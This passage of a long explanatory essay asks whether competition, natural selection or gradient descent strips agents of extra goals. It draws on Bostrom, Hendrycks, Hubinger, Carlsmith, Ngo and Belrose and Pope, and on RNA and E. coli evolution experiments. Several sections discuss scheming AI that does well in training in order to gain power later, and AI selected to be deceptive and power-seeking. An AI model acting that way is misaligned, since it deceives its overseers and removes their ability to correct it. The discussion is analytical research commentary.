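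A self-replicating probe needs software, star maps and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions about what to do at the end might add one part in a billion to this. The data store would be a small part of the probe, which also needs fuel, engines, shielding and factory equipment. If the store made up a thousandth of the probe's mass, and speed fell in proportion to the added mass, the builders would travel slower by one part in a trillion. When the spreaders had covered ten billion light-years, the builders would be 0.01 light-years behind, or under four light-days. Collisions with meteorites and the uneven spacing of stars would affect their progress far more.

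The result is similar if the instructions reduce the number of copies a probe makes but not its speed. A probe that stopped to reproduce every ten light-years would go through a billion generations in ten billion light-years. With a disadvantage of one part in a trillion per generation, the ratio of builders to spreaders would fall by 0.1 percent over the whole journey.

These numbers are guesses, and the argument holds only if they are small. If the instructions slowed the probes by one part in ten thousand, the builders would finish a million light-years behind, about ten times the width of the Milky Way. The builders could shorten the instructions by telling the probes to obey a later message from home, but each probe would then need a secure way to check who sent it.

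**The race covers a limited distance.** The gap between the two civilisations grows with distance, so with unlimited free territory even a tiny handicap would eventually let the spreaders surround the builders and take nearly everything beyond. With a handicap of one part in a trillion, the builders would fall ten light-years behind after ten trillion light-years. But the universe's expansion carries distant galaxies away, so only those within some billions of light-years are reachable.

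**The goal has to survive copying.** If each copy has a probability μ of losing the goal and no lineage ever regains it, a fraction (1 − μ)ⁿ of lineages still has it after n generations. Over a billion generations, an error rate of one in a trillion leaves the goal in 99.9 percent of lineages, while one in a billion leaves it in 37 percent. Computers can keep copying errors very rare by comparing several copies of the same data. Bostrom is more worried about changes that come from learning, growth and new combinations of modules, which are harder to check. He suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the founding laws, which would include requirements to pass on this desire and to make checks stricter as technology improved.

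A lineage that lost the goal would gain almost nothing during the race, since it would be hardly any faster. It would gain an advantage afterwards, if it kept arming itself while the builders began to spend resources on happy lives. The builders therefore also need to be able to defend what they hold without using all their resources, or they could never start building. The distances between stars might help them, because an attacker must bring its forces across light-years.

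**Agents also have to be patient.** The builders must put off what they want for billions of years. If an agent values a reward 1 percent less for each year of delay, a reward a thousand years away is worth only 0.004 percent of its full value to that agent. Such an agent would stop and build at the first star that suited it. It might be easier to program patience into a probe than to find a person who has it, but someone patient would still have to want to launch the probe.

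Even if all this works, the builders get less than half of what they would have had without rivals. Both sides use up resources during the race to gain a little speed, and the builders can't safely stop until little new territory remains to claim. Postponement preserves their interest in happy lives, but they don't act on it during the race, so their behaviour gives no sign of it. Bostrom's uploads may be worse off than the builders, since competition for a living wage has no obvious end. He mentions agents that stay competitive only by permanently suppressing their inclinations.

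### Is intelligence the goal that remains?

The estimate for the probes assumes that an agent can write down a goal and still understand it much later. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted in April 2026 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, argues that this is harder than it looks. People who worry about AI often say that almost any goal gives an agent reason to protect itself, gather resources and become more capable. The essay restates the philosopher Nick Land's view that selection turns these drives from means into ends. Land expects the pursuit of intelligence for its own sake to prevail over other goals.

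According to the essay, a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist among possible minds, but it is unlikely to win after realistic training, self-modification and competition. One reason is that an agent that keeps learning will change its basic concepts, perhaps many times, and each time it must work out what a paperclip is in the new terms. This is easy for someone ordering paperclips from a shop, but an agent that plans the use of whole galaxies in terms of some future physics would have to keep connecting that physics to the human concept of a paperclip. It would also have to resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. A rival that pursued power directly could avoid this effort.

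The essay doesn't estimate the resources that translation needs. An agent has to translate its goal when its concepts change, which probably happens much less often than it makes decisions. If it has postponed making paperclips, it can postpone most of the translation too, provided it stores enough of its old concepts to translate later. It might still get the translation wrong and make something that nobody today would call a paperclip. It would then have a different extra goal, and would be no closer to a pure optimiser.

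The rival must also translate its goals. Intelligence and power are human concepts too, and an agent that values them for themselves must decide what counts as having more of them each time its picture of the world changes. It may have to decide whether a faster copy of itself is more intelligent or merely faster, or whether it still exists after merging with another agent. These questions are arguably harder than deciding what counts as a paperclip. Translation affects competition only through the difference in the resources the two agents use for it, and that difference could favour the paperclip maximiser. A system that copies itself by fixed rules, as a computer virus does, avoids translation, but it doesn't pursue intelligence.

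Concepts can also change without disturbing goals. Physics students rarely change their taste in art when they learn quantum mechanics, although it gives them a radically different account of what the world is made of. But people who lose their belief in God sometimes change what they live for. Whether goals change therefore seems to depend on which concepts change, and a vastly more intelligent agent might go through many more of the conceptual changes that disrupt goals.

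The usual defence of the paperclip maximiser is that it can do science and hoard computers for now without valuing either for its own sake. According to the essay, this does produce the right behaviour, but selection also depends on whether an agent's motives hold up under reflection and surprise, and valuing intelligence for its own sake should help there. That may be so, but an agent that enjoys thinking could also over-invest in it. In the earlier slot machine example, with tickets at 0.02 each, a player who wants money stops at 0.8, which takes five tickets on average and leaves an average profit of 0.80. A player who enjoys collecting tickets and holds out for 0.95 needs twenty on average and is left with 0.575. An agent that wanted the most intelligence in the long run would avoid this mistake, but it would then act much like a patient paperclip maximiser and have no obvious advantage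 over one.

A commenter on the essay objects that ants are enormously successful without being clever, because they fit their surroundings so well. Small digital agents that replicated using almost no resources, and copied useful tricks from competitors, might beat very intelligent ones by being fast, numerous and varied. The reply is that ants aren't competing with people to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This is a fair point about ants, but it doesn't address the small digital agents, which could adapt much faster. Thinking takes energy, so once agents have found most of the useful discoveries, a simpler agent that uses less energy on thinking might win. Selection would then work against the goal that Land expects to survive.

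The essay also draws on human history. Evolution gave people simple drives for status and exploration, and general intelligence turned these into category theory, Antarctic expeditions and ruinous obsessions with chess. This is reasonable evidence that intelligence changes goals, but intelligence seems to have added new goals rather than replaced the old ones. People who study abstract mathematics still want dinner and still flirt, as the essay notes.

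The author lists five findings that would count against the essay's view:

- Increasingly capable AI models keep their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting toward a general interest in keeping their options open.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments.
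- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AI systems.
- A single agent locks in a simple goal before selection can act on it.

Contests between agents with different goals would test the claim about selection most directly. Findings about whether models keep or lose their training targets are better evidence of how learning affects goals. If models did lose their targets, this would support Land only if the new goals tended toward intelligence, and they might just as easily have no common direction.

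### When people do the selecting

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI systems well before any race through space. He argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some designs spread more than others. He expects companies and governments under competitive pressure to hand more decisions to the most effective systems they can get, and he expects these systems to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich set out this argument and respond to it.

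A selfish agent need not be a pure optimiser, however. Macaques look after their own interests and still play. Even if Hendrycks is entirely right, competition could produce AI systems that fight over resources and use some of them on pursuits that benefit no one.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets the three conditions, yet breeders have produced gentle and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. AI counted as domesticated when they wrote, because people decided which systems to develop, copy and release. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. But what spreads depends on what the people doing the selecting want, so selfish systems have no automatic advantage.

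So an extra goal's use of resources counts against it only if the selectors notice and mind. Breeders keep the floppy ears of cocker spaniels because buyers like them, and a company might keep a chatbot's fondness for jokes for the same reason. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin as saying that people can select only for external and visible features, while nature acts on every internal organ. A company that pays for computing time will notice a goal that slows its system, but it can't easily notice one that occupies spare parameters and never affects the output.

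Competition between companies could still produce systems that no company set out to build. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They acknowledge that AI has far more uses and that its designers understand its inner workings much less. Their examples show that competition needn't favour dangerous products, but airlines that compete on safety also try to save fuel. A market could keep AI systems docile while removing every pursuit that added to electricity costs, so domestication answers the worry about selfishness better than the worry about extra goals.

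AI companies also borrow improvements from one another, which Boudry and Friederich say weakens natural selection by mixing the lines of descent. Borrowing could help an extra goal survive, because a company whose system has a fondness for jokes can adopt a competitor's better reasoning method and keep the jokes. It could also make the goal easier to remove. Berglas expects AI systems to consist of interchangeable components, so that a system that finds a better theorem prover discards the old one. If a goal had its own component, the system or its owner could discard it just as easily.

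Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selfish and domineering systems would be likely to emerge if AI systems went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. But they doubt that superintelligent systems would submit to blind selection, since such systems could plan their own development. An agent that plans its own development has a reason to keep its present goals, because it judges every proposed change by them. If several such agents are in close competition, though, the ones whose plans lead to the fastest growth will still spread the most, so an agent can use foresight to protect its goals only if doing so doesn't make it fall too far behind.

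### A single dominant power

Bostrom thinks that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could reliably sustain this. A singleton might be a world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that enforces itself. A smaller power could protect hobbies within its borders, but it would then grow more slowly than neighbours that did not, and competition between powers would bring selection back. Powers that expected this might give up their hobbies before anyone attacked them.

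A singleton has no such neighbours, so it can change which agents do well. In the earlier example, agents without hobbies grew by 3 percent a year and hobbyists by 2 percent. If each group held half the resources, a tax that moved half a percentage point of growth from the first group to the hobbyists would let both grow at 2.5 percent, and the hobbyists' share would stop falling. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban because they would let outsourcing continue wherever it was most productive. He also warns that a singleton could turn into a permanent, worldwide tyranny.

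This argument doesn't require a singleton to have good or complicated goals. A paperclip maximiser that defeated every rival could make paperclips without fear of competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this possibility the real crux. It answers that a singleton must still repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats that it can't fully predict, all of which take intelligence. But a singleton can do these things as a means to more paperclips. It also only has to do them well enough to survive, because there is no competitor to take its resources if it is slightly inefficient. Selection needs variants that spread at different rates, and a single agent provides none unless its own parts or copies begin to compete. Berglas expects the winner of his contest to break up into competing AIs, and Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to prevent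 challenges from within.

Competition might still remove extra goals on the way to dominance, but slightly slower growth has little time to matter in a short contest. Suppose an agent with extra goals doubles its resources every month and has a one-month head start over a rival without them, whose growth rate is 1 percent higher. The rival would need about 100 months to catch up, during which the leader would double its resources 100 times. The leader would almost certainly use up the planet's resources before then, so the agent that started earlier would win whatever its goals.

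Besides a singleton, Assadi thinks two other things could stop competition from deciding the future. One is strong coordination among many powers, and the other is a strong advantage for defenders, which would let each community ignore what its neighbours did. If none of the three exists, he finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world somewhere that almost nobody would have chosen. If each had an even chance of being absent, given that the ones before it were absent, the probability that all three are absent would be one in eight. Any of these protections could also be temporary, because the problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

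Assadi notes that competition seems weak at present, which he attributes partly to rapid technological change. Practices that suit one level of technology don't have time to spread everywhere before the next arrives. If progress eventually slowed, selection would have longer to work. AI might prevent this by preserving values, since an AI system doesn't have to age and its owners could reset it to an earlier state if its goals changed.

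A future shaped by evolution need not contain only pure optimisers. Assadi's main historical example is agriculture, which spread because farmers could feed more people from the same land and so tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, and probably few people would have chosen the change. Competition changed how nearly everyone lived, but farmers kept singing, dancing and playing games.

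## Does training favour a single simple goal?

A network in training has no rivals to compete with. But many researchers think training tends to find compact solutions, and a network with one goal looks more compact than a network with twenty. If they are right, training could reduce the number of goals even when none of them lowers the reward.

### The compression argument

Suppose a network trains on one enormous maze and has to output the path from start to finish. It could store the route as a list of turns, which would take 10,000 bits if the route passes 10,000 junctions with a choice of left or right at each. A program that searches for a path through any maze might take 2,000 bits, however large the maze is. Hubinger and colleagues use a maze of this kind to argue that a training process that favours short descriptions might produce a mesa-optimiser that searches for the path itself.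 It could then solve any maze, although it had trained on only one.

The same reasoning seems to apply to goals. A network with twenty separate drives has to store what triggers each one and how to settle conflicts between them. Twenty drives form 190 pairs, so storing a separate rule for each pair would take a lot of space. A single goal that led to the same behaviour would need none of these rules, so a preference for compactness should favour it.

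The saving may be smaller than this suggests. A network could give each drive a strength and follow the strongest, which takes twenty numbers instead of 190 rules. The saving also depends on the task. Chess and Go have vast numbers of positions, but one general method of looking ahead works in all of them. A network trained on random labels saves nothing, because it must memorise every label. Similarly, if the behaviour that earns reward has no common pattern, no single goal will summarise it.

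Hubinger and colleagues also offer a simple model of when training produces a planner at all. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. It takes f(x) of these bits to build a network that can do x bits of searching for itself, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

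(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this largest. The network's own search counts in full every time, because it works on whatever situation has come up. For example, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is only 5, and tuning in advance supplies 997.5 bits for each situation. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50 and tuning supplies 75. With 200, all the effort should go into search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It gives a reason to expect planners in varied environments, but the planner's goal doesn't appear in it.

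### Why compact solutions might be easier to find

Rules such as weight decay put some direct pressure on a network's size, though they may do little in large language models. Counting parameter settings gives a more general reason to expect compact solutions. Suppose an algorithm works only if 1,000 of a network's parameters have the right sign, while the rest can take any value. A random setting then has a 1 in 2^1000 chance of implementing it. An algorithm that needs 1,050 correct signs is 2^50 (about a million billion) times rarer, even though fifty parameters are a negligible part of a large network. If training landed at random on one of the settings that score equally well, it would almost certainly land on the more compact algorithm.

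Some evidence supports such a tendency. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) cites work by Mingard showing that networks with random parameters compute simple functions more often than complicated ones. Carlsmith is less impressed by a related theorem, the Levin bound, which caps the probability that random parameters compute a function f at 2^(−K(f) + c), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f and c is the same for every function. He suspects that the bound is nearly uninformative, because for any way of choosing functions at random, one can design a code that gives the more likely functions shorter descriptions.

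However, gradient descent starts from one setting and moves in small steps rather than choosing settings at random, so it may not reach a compact algorithm if everything nearby performs badly. An algorithm that is compact in code also needn't be compact in a network. A programmer can write a search as a short loop, but a standard network passes each input through its layers once. Unless it can write out intermediate steps and read them back, it might need a separate copy of the search machinery for each round. A collection of simple habits could then take fewer parameters than a planner with one goal.

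Training data can also outweigh a preference for compactness. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 goals of an unwanted kind for every goal of the wanted kind. If each step of gradient descent halved the remaining options, 100 steps would offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But no number of steps can separate goals that, like gathering keys and opening chests, lead to the same results in training. Compactness therefore matters most among goals that earn the same reward, and the more compact of these may well be an extra goal.

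### When thinking time is short

Designers can penalise computing time as well as size, or limit computing time by fixing the number of layers. Hubinger and colleagues expect such limits to make planners less common, because training will work out good responses in advance and store them as habits. They speculate that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimiser. But they also argue that when planners do arise, a time limit favours those with proxy goals, because modelling the core objective in full takes a lot of computation.

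For example, suppose an animal that can plan pursues either food or descendants. If it pursues food, it only has to predict how much food each plan will bring. If it pursues descendants, it must also predict how the food will affect its health, how its health will affect mating, and how many of its young will survive. Using invented numbers, say that judging a plan takes the food-seeker 10 steps of thought and the descendant-seeker 200. With 1,000 steps available, the food-seeker can compare 100 plans and the descendant-seeker only five.

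If plan values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n plans is worth n/(n + 1) on average. The descendant-seeker's best plan is worth 0.833. The food-seeker's best plan scores 0.990 for food, but food is an imperfect guide to reproduction. If the plan brings only 90 percent as much reproductive success, it is worth 0.891, and the food-seeker leaves more descendants even though it doesn't care about them. With more time to think, the descendant-seeker leaves more.

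| Steps of thought available | Plans compared by the food-seeker | Its reproductive success | Plans compared by the descendant-seeker | Its reproductive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 0.878 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.891 | 5 | 0.833 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.896 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.899 | 50 | 0.980 |

The two do equally well at 1,700 steps. Below that, selection favours the proxy goal because thinking uses a lot of resources. People usually expect resource costs to have the opposite effect.

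Hubinger and colleagues give the extreme example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. This child would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Real children don't have to, because humans evolved to dislike pain. A proxy like this helps only if its link to the core objective is fairly stable, though the link needn't be perfect. In a more complicated environment, using a proxy saves more reasoning, and more things could serve as proxies.

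An agent with a single goal could avoid much of the work of choosing subgoals by remembering its conclusions. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo points out that utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, rarely calculate the effects of an action from first principles. They usually pursue familiar subgoals, so the effort of choosing those subgoals is spread over many actions. Ngo adds that an agent with many unconnected values may be slower, because it has no method for settling conflicts between them. He compares it to religious scholars who endlessly debate how each old rule applies to modern life.

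An animal that had learned that food leads to descendants could likewise judge most plans by food alone. But it would have to learn the connection first, and a newborn that didn't want food in the meantime would starve. Carlsmith suggests that once a network has stored the conclusion that it should do well in training, gradient descent might preserve that conclusion and remove the goal behind it. In the same way, an animal that sought food in order to have descendants could lose that goal and still seek food.

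### When descriptions must be short

Hubinger and colleagues expect that a penalty on description length, the number of bits needed to specify a goal or an algorithm, will usually favour proxies over the core objective, even though the core objective is one goal and the proxies are many. Food and pain are closely tied to what an animal senses, so goals about them are short to specify. To care about the spread of their genes, early humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of everything that affects reproduction, because nothing they could see or hear revealed that DNA existed. There are also far more proxy goals than accurate versions of the core objective, so some proxy is likely to be shorter than any accurate version.

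Suppose each proxy, such as food, warmth or safety, takes 100 bits to specify, while descendants take 10,000. An animal needs more than food to survive, but ten proxies still take only 1,000 bits. The penalty discourages an eleventh unless its benefits justify another 100 bits, so it limits the number of proxies without favouring descendants as the goal. The single goal would be shorter only if good performance required more than 100 proxies.

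This pressure is probably stronger in evolution than in training. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify each connection and can only encode the brain in compressed form. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. Hubinger and colleagues call the genome an information funnel and note that ordinary deep learning doesn't have one.

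The core objective may also be shorter to specify for a network trained on text about the world. A language model's training text can include explanations of how engineers train language models, so the model may acquire the concept of reward without having it built in. But people learn about genes at school, and very few make spreading their genes their main goal. Having a concept makes the matching goal easier to adopt, but doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt it.

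Proxies also have an advantage early in training. An agent that wants food has to predict how its actions lead to food, while an agent that wants descendants also has to predict how food leads to descendants. That extra prediction is useless until the agent can find food, and gradient descent improves each part of a network given what the other parts currently do. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a network to become good at pursuing proxies before it starts pursuing the core objective, if it ever does. By then the proxies may be earning nearly all the available reward, which leaves little pressure to replace them.

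### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith has tried to estimate the savings in size and time. He considers *schemers*, AI systems that do well in training because they expect this to help them gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, so training could produce one with a very simple goal. But a schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, while an agent that directly wants what training rewards can skip this reasoning.

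He first estimates how many parameters a concept takes. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each one then takes at most about a million parameters. Even if a schemer's goal needed just one parameter, it would save no more than about a millionth of the network's parameters.

Even this estimate is probably far too high, because a capable network needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand people. To make honesty a goal, training only has to connect that concept to the part of the network that guides its behaviour. If the network has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to give each one its own label. At one parameter per bit, choosing the simplest goal over one of average complexity saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network. Carlsmith compares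 pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but he sees no clear reason why someone who has learned both concepts should need more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi.

To estimate how much computing time scheming takes, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If a schemer uses ten of them to decide to play along, it loses about 0.1 percent of its computing time. Its simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 percent of its parameters, even on the higher estimate of a million parameters per concept. Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more than the simpler goal. He calls the calculation hazy, since a network might do the reasoning alongside other work or remember the result. It is also unclear how many parameters are worth giving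 up to save a step.

He also doubts that either saving decides the outcome. Both could easily matter less than incidental choices, such as how much space engineers give a model to write out its reasoning or when they stop training. The savings may matter more early in training, when a network has fewer useful circuits and less capacity to spare. Similarly, if a harmless extra goal such as a fondness for keys takes only 50 parameters beyond those the network needs to recognise keys, removing it frees almost nothing.

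This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which 50 parameters made an algorithm a million billion times rarer, because the two calculations concern different effects. Freeing 50 parameters hardly raises the reward a network can earn, but when several solutions earn the same reward, training could be much more likely to find one that needs 50 fewer parameters. Carlsmith treats these as separate ways simplicity could matter, and he finds the effect on reward more convincing. Anyone who thinks gradient descent behaves much like random sampling has reason to take 50 bits more seriously than he does.

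A strong preference for simple goals leads to odd predictions, though. If maximising hydrogen were the simplest long-term goal, a network trained to collect gold coins might end up with that goal, even if hydrogen had played no part in its training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. Human goals don't fit them either, because most are obviously connected to survival and reproduction.

### Whether a goal is a separate part

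These estimates assume that a network contains a goal with a measurable length. Carlsmith discusses a toy analysis by Evan Hubinger that adds together the complexity of an agent's model of the world, its method of planning and its goal. The analysis treats the goal as a separate part, and the only one that differs between agents. In 2024, the machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this picture, arguing that a goal needn't be a component of a network. Saying that a system has a goal may just be a convenient way to summarise its behaviour, in which case it makes little sense to count its possible goals or measure their length.

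An observer could describe the key-gathering agent as having two goals, gathering keys and opening chests, or one goal, reaching useful-looking objects. Both descriptions fit its behaviour in the training mazes, so that behaviour doesn't show how many goals it has. The circuits that recognise keys may also help it recognise chests, so perhaps no set of parameters is used only for gathering keys.

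Belrose and Pope also objected to arguments that count possible outcomes of training. Far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both, so similar counting would predict that networks hardly ever work on new data, but they often do. A supporter of the compression argument could answer that a preference for compact solutions explains this success. But that preference would apply to the whole network, and a more compact network needn't have a simpler goal.

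Carlsmith has related doubts about separating goals from everything else. A schemer's extra reasoning might need extra parameters, so a simpler goal could require more complicated machinery. Skills and goals may also be hard to separate. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because he loves it and the other to earn money for making paperclips. The first will probably do it better, because his tastes and habits all concern bricks. Carlsmith puts little weight on this argument when it is applied to AI. If it does hold there, some apparently extra goals are part of what makes an agent good at its task, and training that removed them would lower the reward.

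Belrose and Pope's objection also counts against the claim that proxies are shorter. If a network's goals have no measurable length, nobody can show that, inside the network, the goal of getting food is shorter than the goal of having descendants. The objection doesn't apply to the resources a circuit uses or the reward lost through a behaviour, because researchers can still measure both.

### Values that merge

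An agent could come to act on fewer and broader values even if none of them had its own place in the network. Ngo calls this process *value systematisation*. The agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Ngo's clearest example with values is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for welfare.

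Ngo expects advanced AI systems to start with several values connected to whatever earned them reward, such as obedience, curiosity and access to more tools. Curiosity and access to tools might then merge into a desire for power over the world. Obedience and human morality might merge into a desire to do what people would want in an ideal situation. He compares the process to *grokking*, in which a network that has stopped improving on its training examples gets much better at new ones after further training. The usual explanation is that training favours simple solutions that also work on new data.

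Ngo calls the opposing force conservatism, an agent's tendency to keep the values it has. Gradient descent changes a network gradually, and developers may prefer systems whose values don't shift suddenly. Ngo expects the first AI systems with broad human-level abilities to be more conservative than people, because brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need simplicity more. People don't systematise everything either. They often look for a principle behind their moral judgements, but rarely behind their taste in food.

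Simpler values may not make the whole agent simpler. Ngo notes that a simple aim such as maximising welfare may require very complicated strategies, which the agent also has to store. Describing a goal more briefly doesn't always change it. Suppose a robot wants apples, pears and plums, and then learns the concept of fruit. If it never meets any other fruit, wanting fruit is just a shorter way to represent the same goal, but if it also meets bananas, it now wants something it didn't want before. Greater intelligence can also add goals, as it did when people took up mathematics and chess.

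Merging could still put the remaining goals at risk. Suppose nineteen of an agent's twenty values merge into one. The twentieth is then one of only two, so the agent would be much simpler without it, and Ngo suggests that training might therefore discard it. Values can also become narrower. He imagines an AI system that has learned to acquire resources and then trains in environments where money is the only resource. Pursuing money would earn as much reward there as pursuing resources in general, so a desire for money could replace the broader value if it were simpler.

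Merging and narrowing need not end at the core objective. One natural candidate for the merged goal is getting high reward, which is short and covers everything that training encouraged. Ngo points out that the meaning of this goal becomes unclear once training stops and there is no more reward to get. An agent that kept looking for values with a clear meaning everywhere would tend to move away from reward and towards outcomes in the world. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, has suggested that an agent might care about reward only in episodes that engineers use for training. Ngo replies that this condition has many unclear cases, such as an episode that engineers will use only if the agent behaves in a certain way. Pressure towards simplicity could therefore reduce an agent's twenty goals to a single goal that training never rewarded.

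## What living things keep and lose

Biologists can test parts of this question directly in a laboratory by choosing which traits help organisms reproduce and watching what the population loses over many generations. But most organisms that breed fast enough for this are too simple to want anything. Animals with motives breed slowly, so researchers usually compare populations that separated long ago and try to work out why a trait persisted or disappeared.

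### RNA in a test tube

In an experiment that Mills and colleagues published in 1967, Sol Spiegelman's group let the genetic material of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, multiply outside any cell. This material is RNA, a chain of units called nucleotides, and it carried three genes. The researchers supplied nucleotides and the enzyme that copies the RNA, so it could multiply without using its genes. They repeatedly moved a little of the mixture into a fresh tube.

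After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost all three genes but kept the stretch that the copying enzyme recognises, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. *Protein engineering* reports that the shortened molecule multiplied 15 times faster than its ancestor. Sources differ on how much it shrank. *Viruses and Evolution* gives a fall from 4,217 nucleotides to 218, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* gives a fall from 3,300 to 470 for one of Spiegelman's molecules. In both accounts, the RNA lost more than 85 percent of its length.

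Shorter chains outcompeted longer ones because they take less time to copy. Suppose copying time is proportional to length and a mutant is 10 percent shorter than the original. While the original doubles ten times, the mutant doubles about eleven times, which roughly doubles its numbers relative to the original. Few mutations in animals give an advantage nearly that large.

Manfred Eigen later showed that the starting molecule hardly mattered. He mixed the enzyme and nucleotides without any RNA, and under the right conditions a replicating RNA appeared and evolved into something similar to Spiegelman's short molecule. Besides shortening the RNA, selection also made it more resistant to ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders copying. When Spiegelman's group added a little of the chemical, the RNA acquired three small mutations within 25 transfers.

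The experiment met all the conditions for a resource cost to remove a trait. Every extra nucleotide slowed copying, selection depended almost entirely on copying speed, deletions arose often, and the researchers allowed plenty of time. They also supplied the enzyme themselves, so the genes no longer provided a benefit. In nature, an RNA without the gene for the virus's protein coat would be at a serious disadvantage. The experiment shows that selection can remove most of a replicator's genetic material, but RNA has no desires, and a motive uses a far smaller share of an animal's resources than those genes took up in the RNA chain.

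### Bacteria on a single sugar

In Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, the cells keep most of their ordinary machinery. The experiment began in 1988 with twelve populations whose only usable food was glucose. Each day the researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where the cells double between six and seven times. After 20,000 generations, the bacteria were about 70 percent fitter on glucose than their ancestors. In all that time, they had apparently not used their ability to live on other foods.

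Cooper and Lenski reported in 2000 that this ability had declined sharply. They measured respiration on many foods and found similar losses across the populations, mostly during the period when fitness on glucose rose fastest. They concluded that the main cause was trade-offs, in which a mutation that helps on glucose does harm on other foods. Such a mutation might save resources by switching off unused machinery, but it might instead, for example, make an enzyme better at handling one sugar and worse at handling another.

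The rival explanation was that the losses came from random damage accumulating in unused genes. Some of the populations had become *mutators*, with defective DNA repair and mutation rates up to about 100 times higher than normal. If random damage caused the losses, the mutators should have lost much more than the other populations. Cooper and Lenski found that they had lost only slightly more, a difference too small to rule out chance.

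*Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (Leiby and Marx, 2014) measured growth instead of respiration and reached the opposite conclusion. Leiby and Marx first repeated the respiration tests and found that respiration had declined even on glucose, the food on which the bacteria had plainly improved. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the test detected respiration although the cells did not grow. Their growth measurements showed more gains than losses at 20,000 generations, and the mutators showed large losses only later.

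| Strains | Faster than ancestor, 20,000 generations | Slower, 20,000 generations | Faster, 50,000 generations | Slower, 50,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutators | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |
| Others | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |

At 50,000 generations, 75 percent of the changes in mutators were losses, compared with 39 percent in strains with normal mutation rates, counting each combination of strain and food separately. If resource savings had been the main cause, the strains with normal rates should have lost these abilities too.

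Random mutations often make proteins less stable, and cooler conditions can partly make up for this. At 50,000 generations, mutators had completely lost the ability to grow on a food in 61 cases. Growth returned in 35 of these cases when Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C. The other strains regained growth in 6 of 23 cases. Many of the mutators' proteins therefore seem to have been damaged rather than lost.

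Growth did not decline more on foods that need many extra genes, even though more genes offer more targets for harmful mutations. This result fits the random damage explanation less well. Trade-offs also explain some individual losses, such as the early loss in every population of the ability to use ribose, another sugar. Leiby and Marx accept that only experiments on single mutations can settle the cause of each loss.

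Arithmetic helps explain why resource savings play a small role. A cell with a switched-off gene mainly has to copy the gene's DNA, which puts the cell at a disadvantage of about two parts in a million for every 1,000 letters. At that rate, selection would take about 2.3 million generations to reduce the gene from half the population to 1 percent. If the gene still made an average amount of protein, the disadvantage would be about 0.0007, and the same fall would take about 6,700 generations. So 50,000 generations were enough for selection to remove a useless gene that was active, but far too few to remove one that was switched off.

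Some of the abilities that seemed unused may also have been useful. Over the first 2,000 generations, the populations gained fitness in other environments more often than they lost it. *The Origins of Specialization*, a commentary on the experiment, mentions a colleague who had assumed that the bacteria had lost their unused functions. But a cell that eats only glucose must still make its other components, which requires some of the same chemical pathways as using other foods. The bacteria also excrete acetate and can use it after the glucose has run out. One population contains a lineage that has specialised in feeding on the remains of dead cells.

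An extra goal that brought no benefit could decay in the same way, at a rate set by how often mutations occurred and not by how many resources the goal used. Selection would preserve a proxy goal that still helped by removing animals in which it was damaged.

### Animals bred to learn

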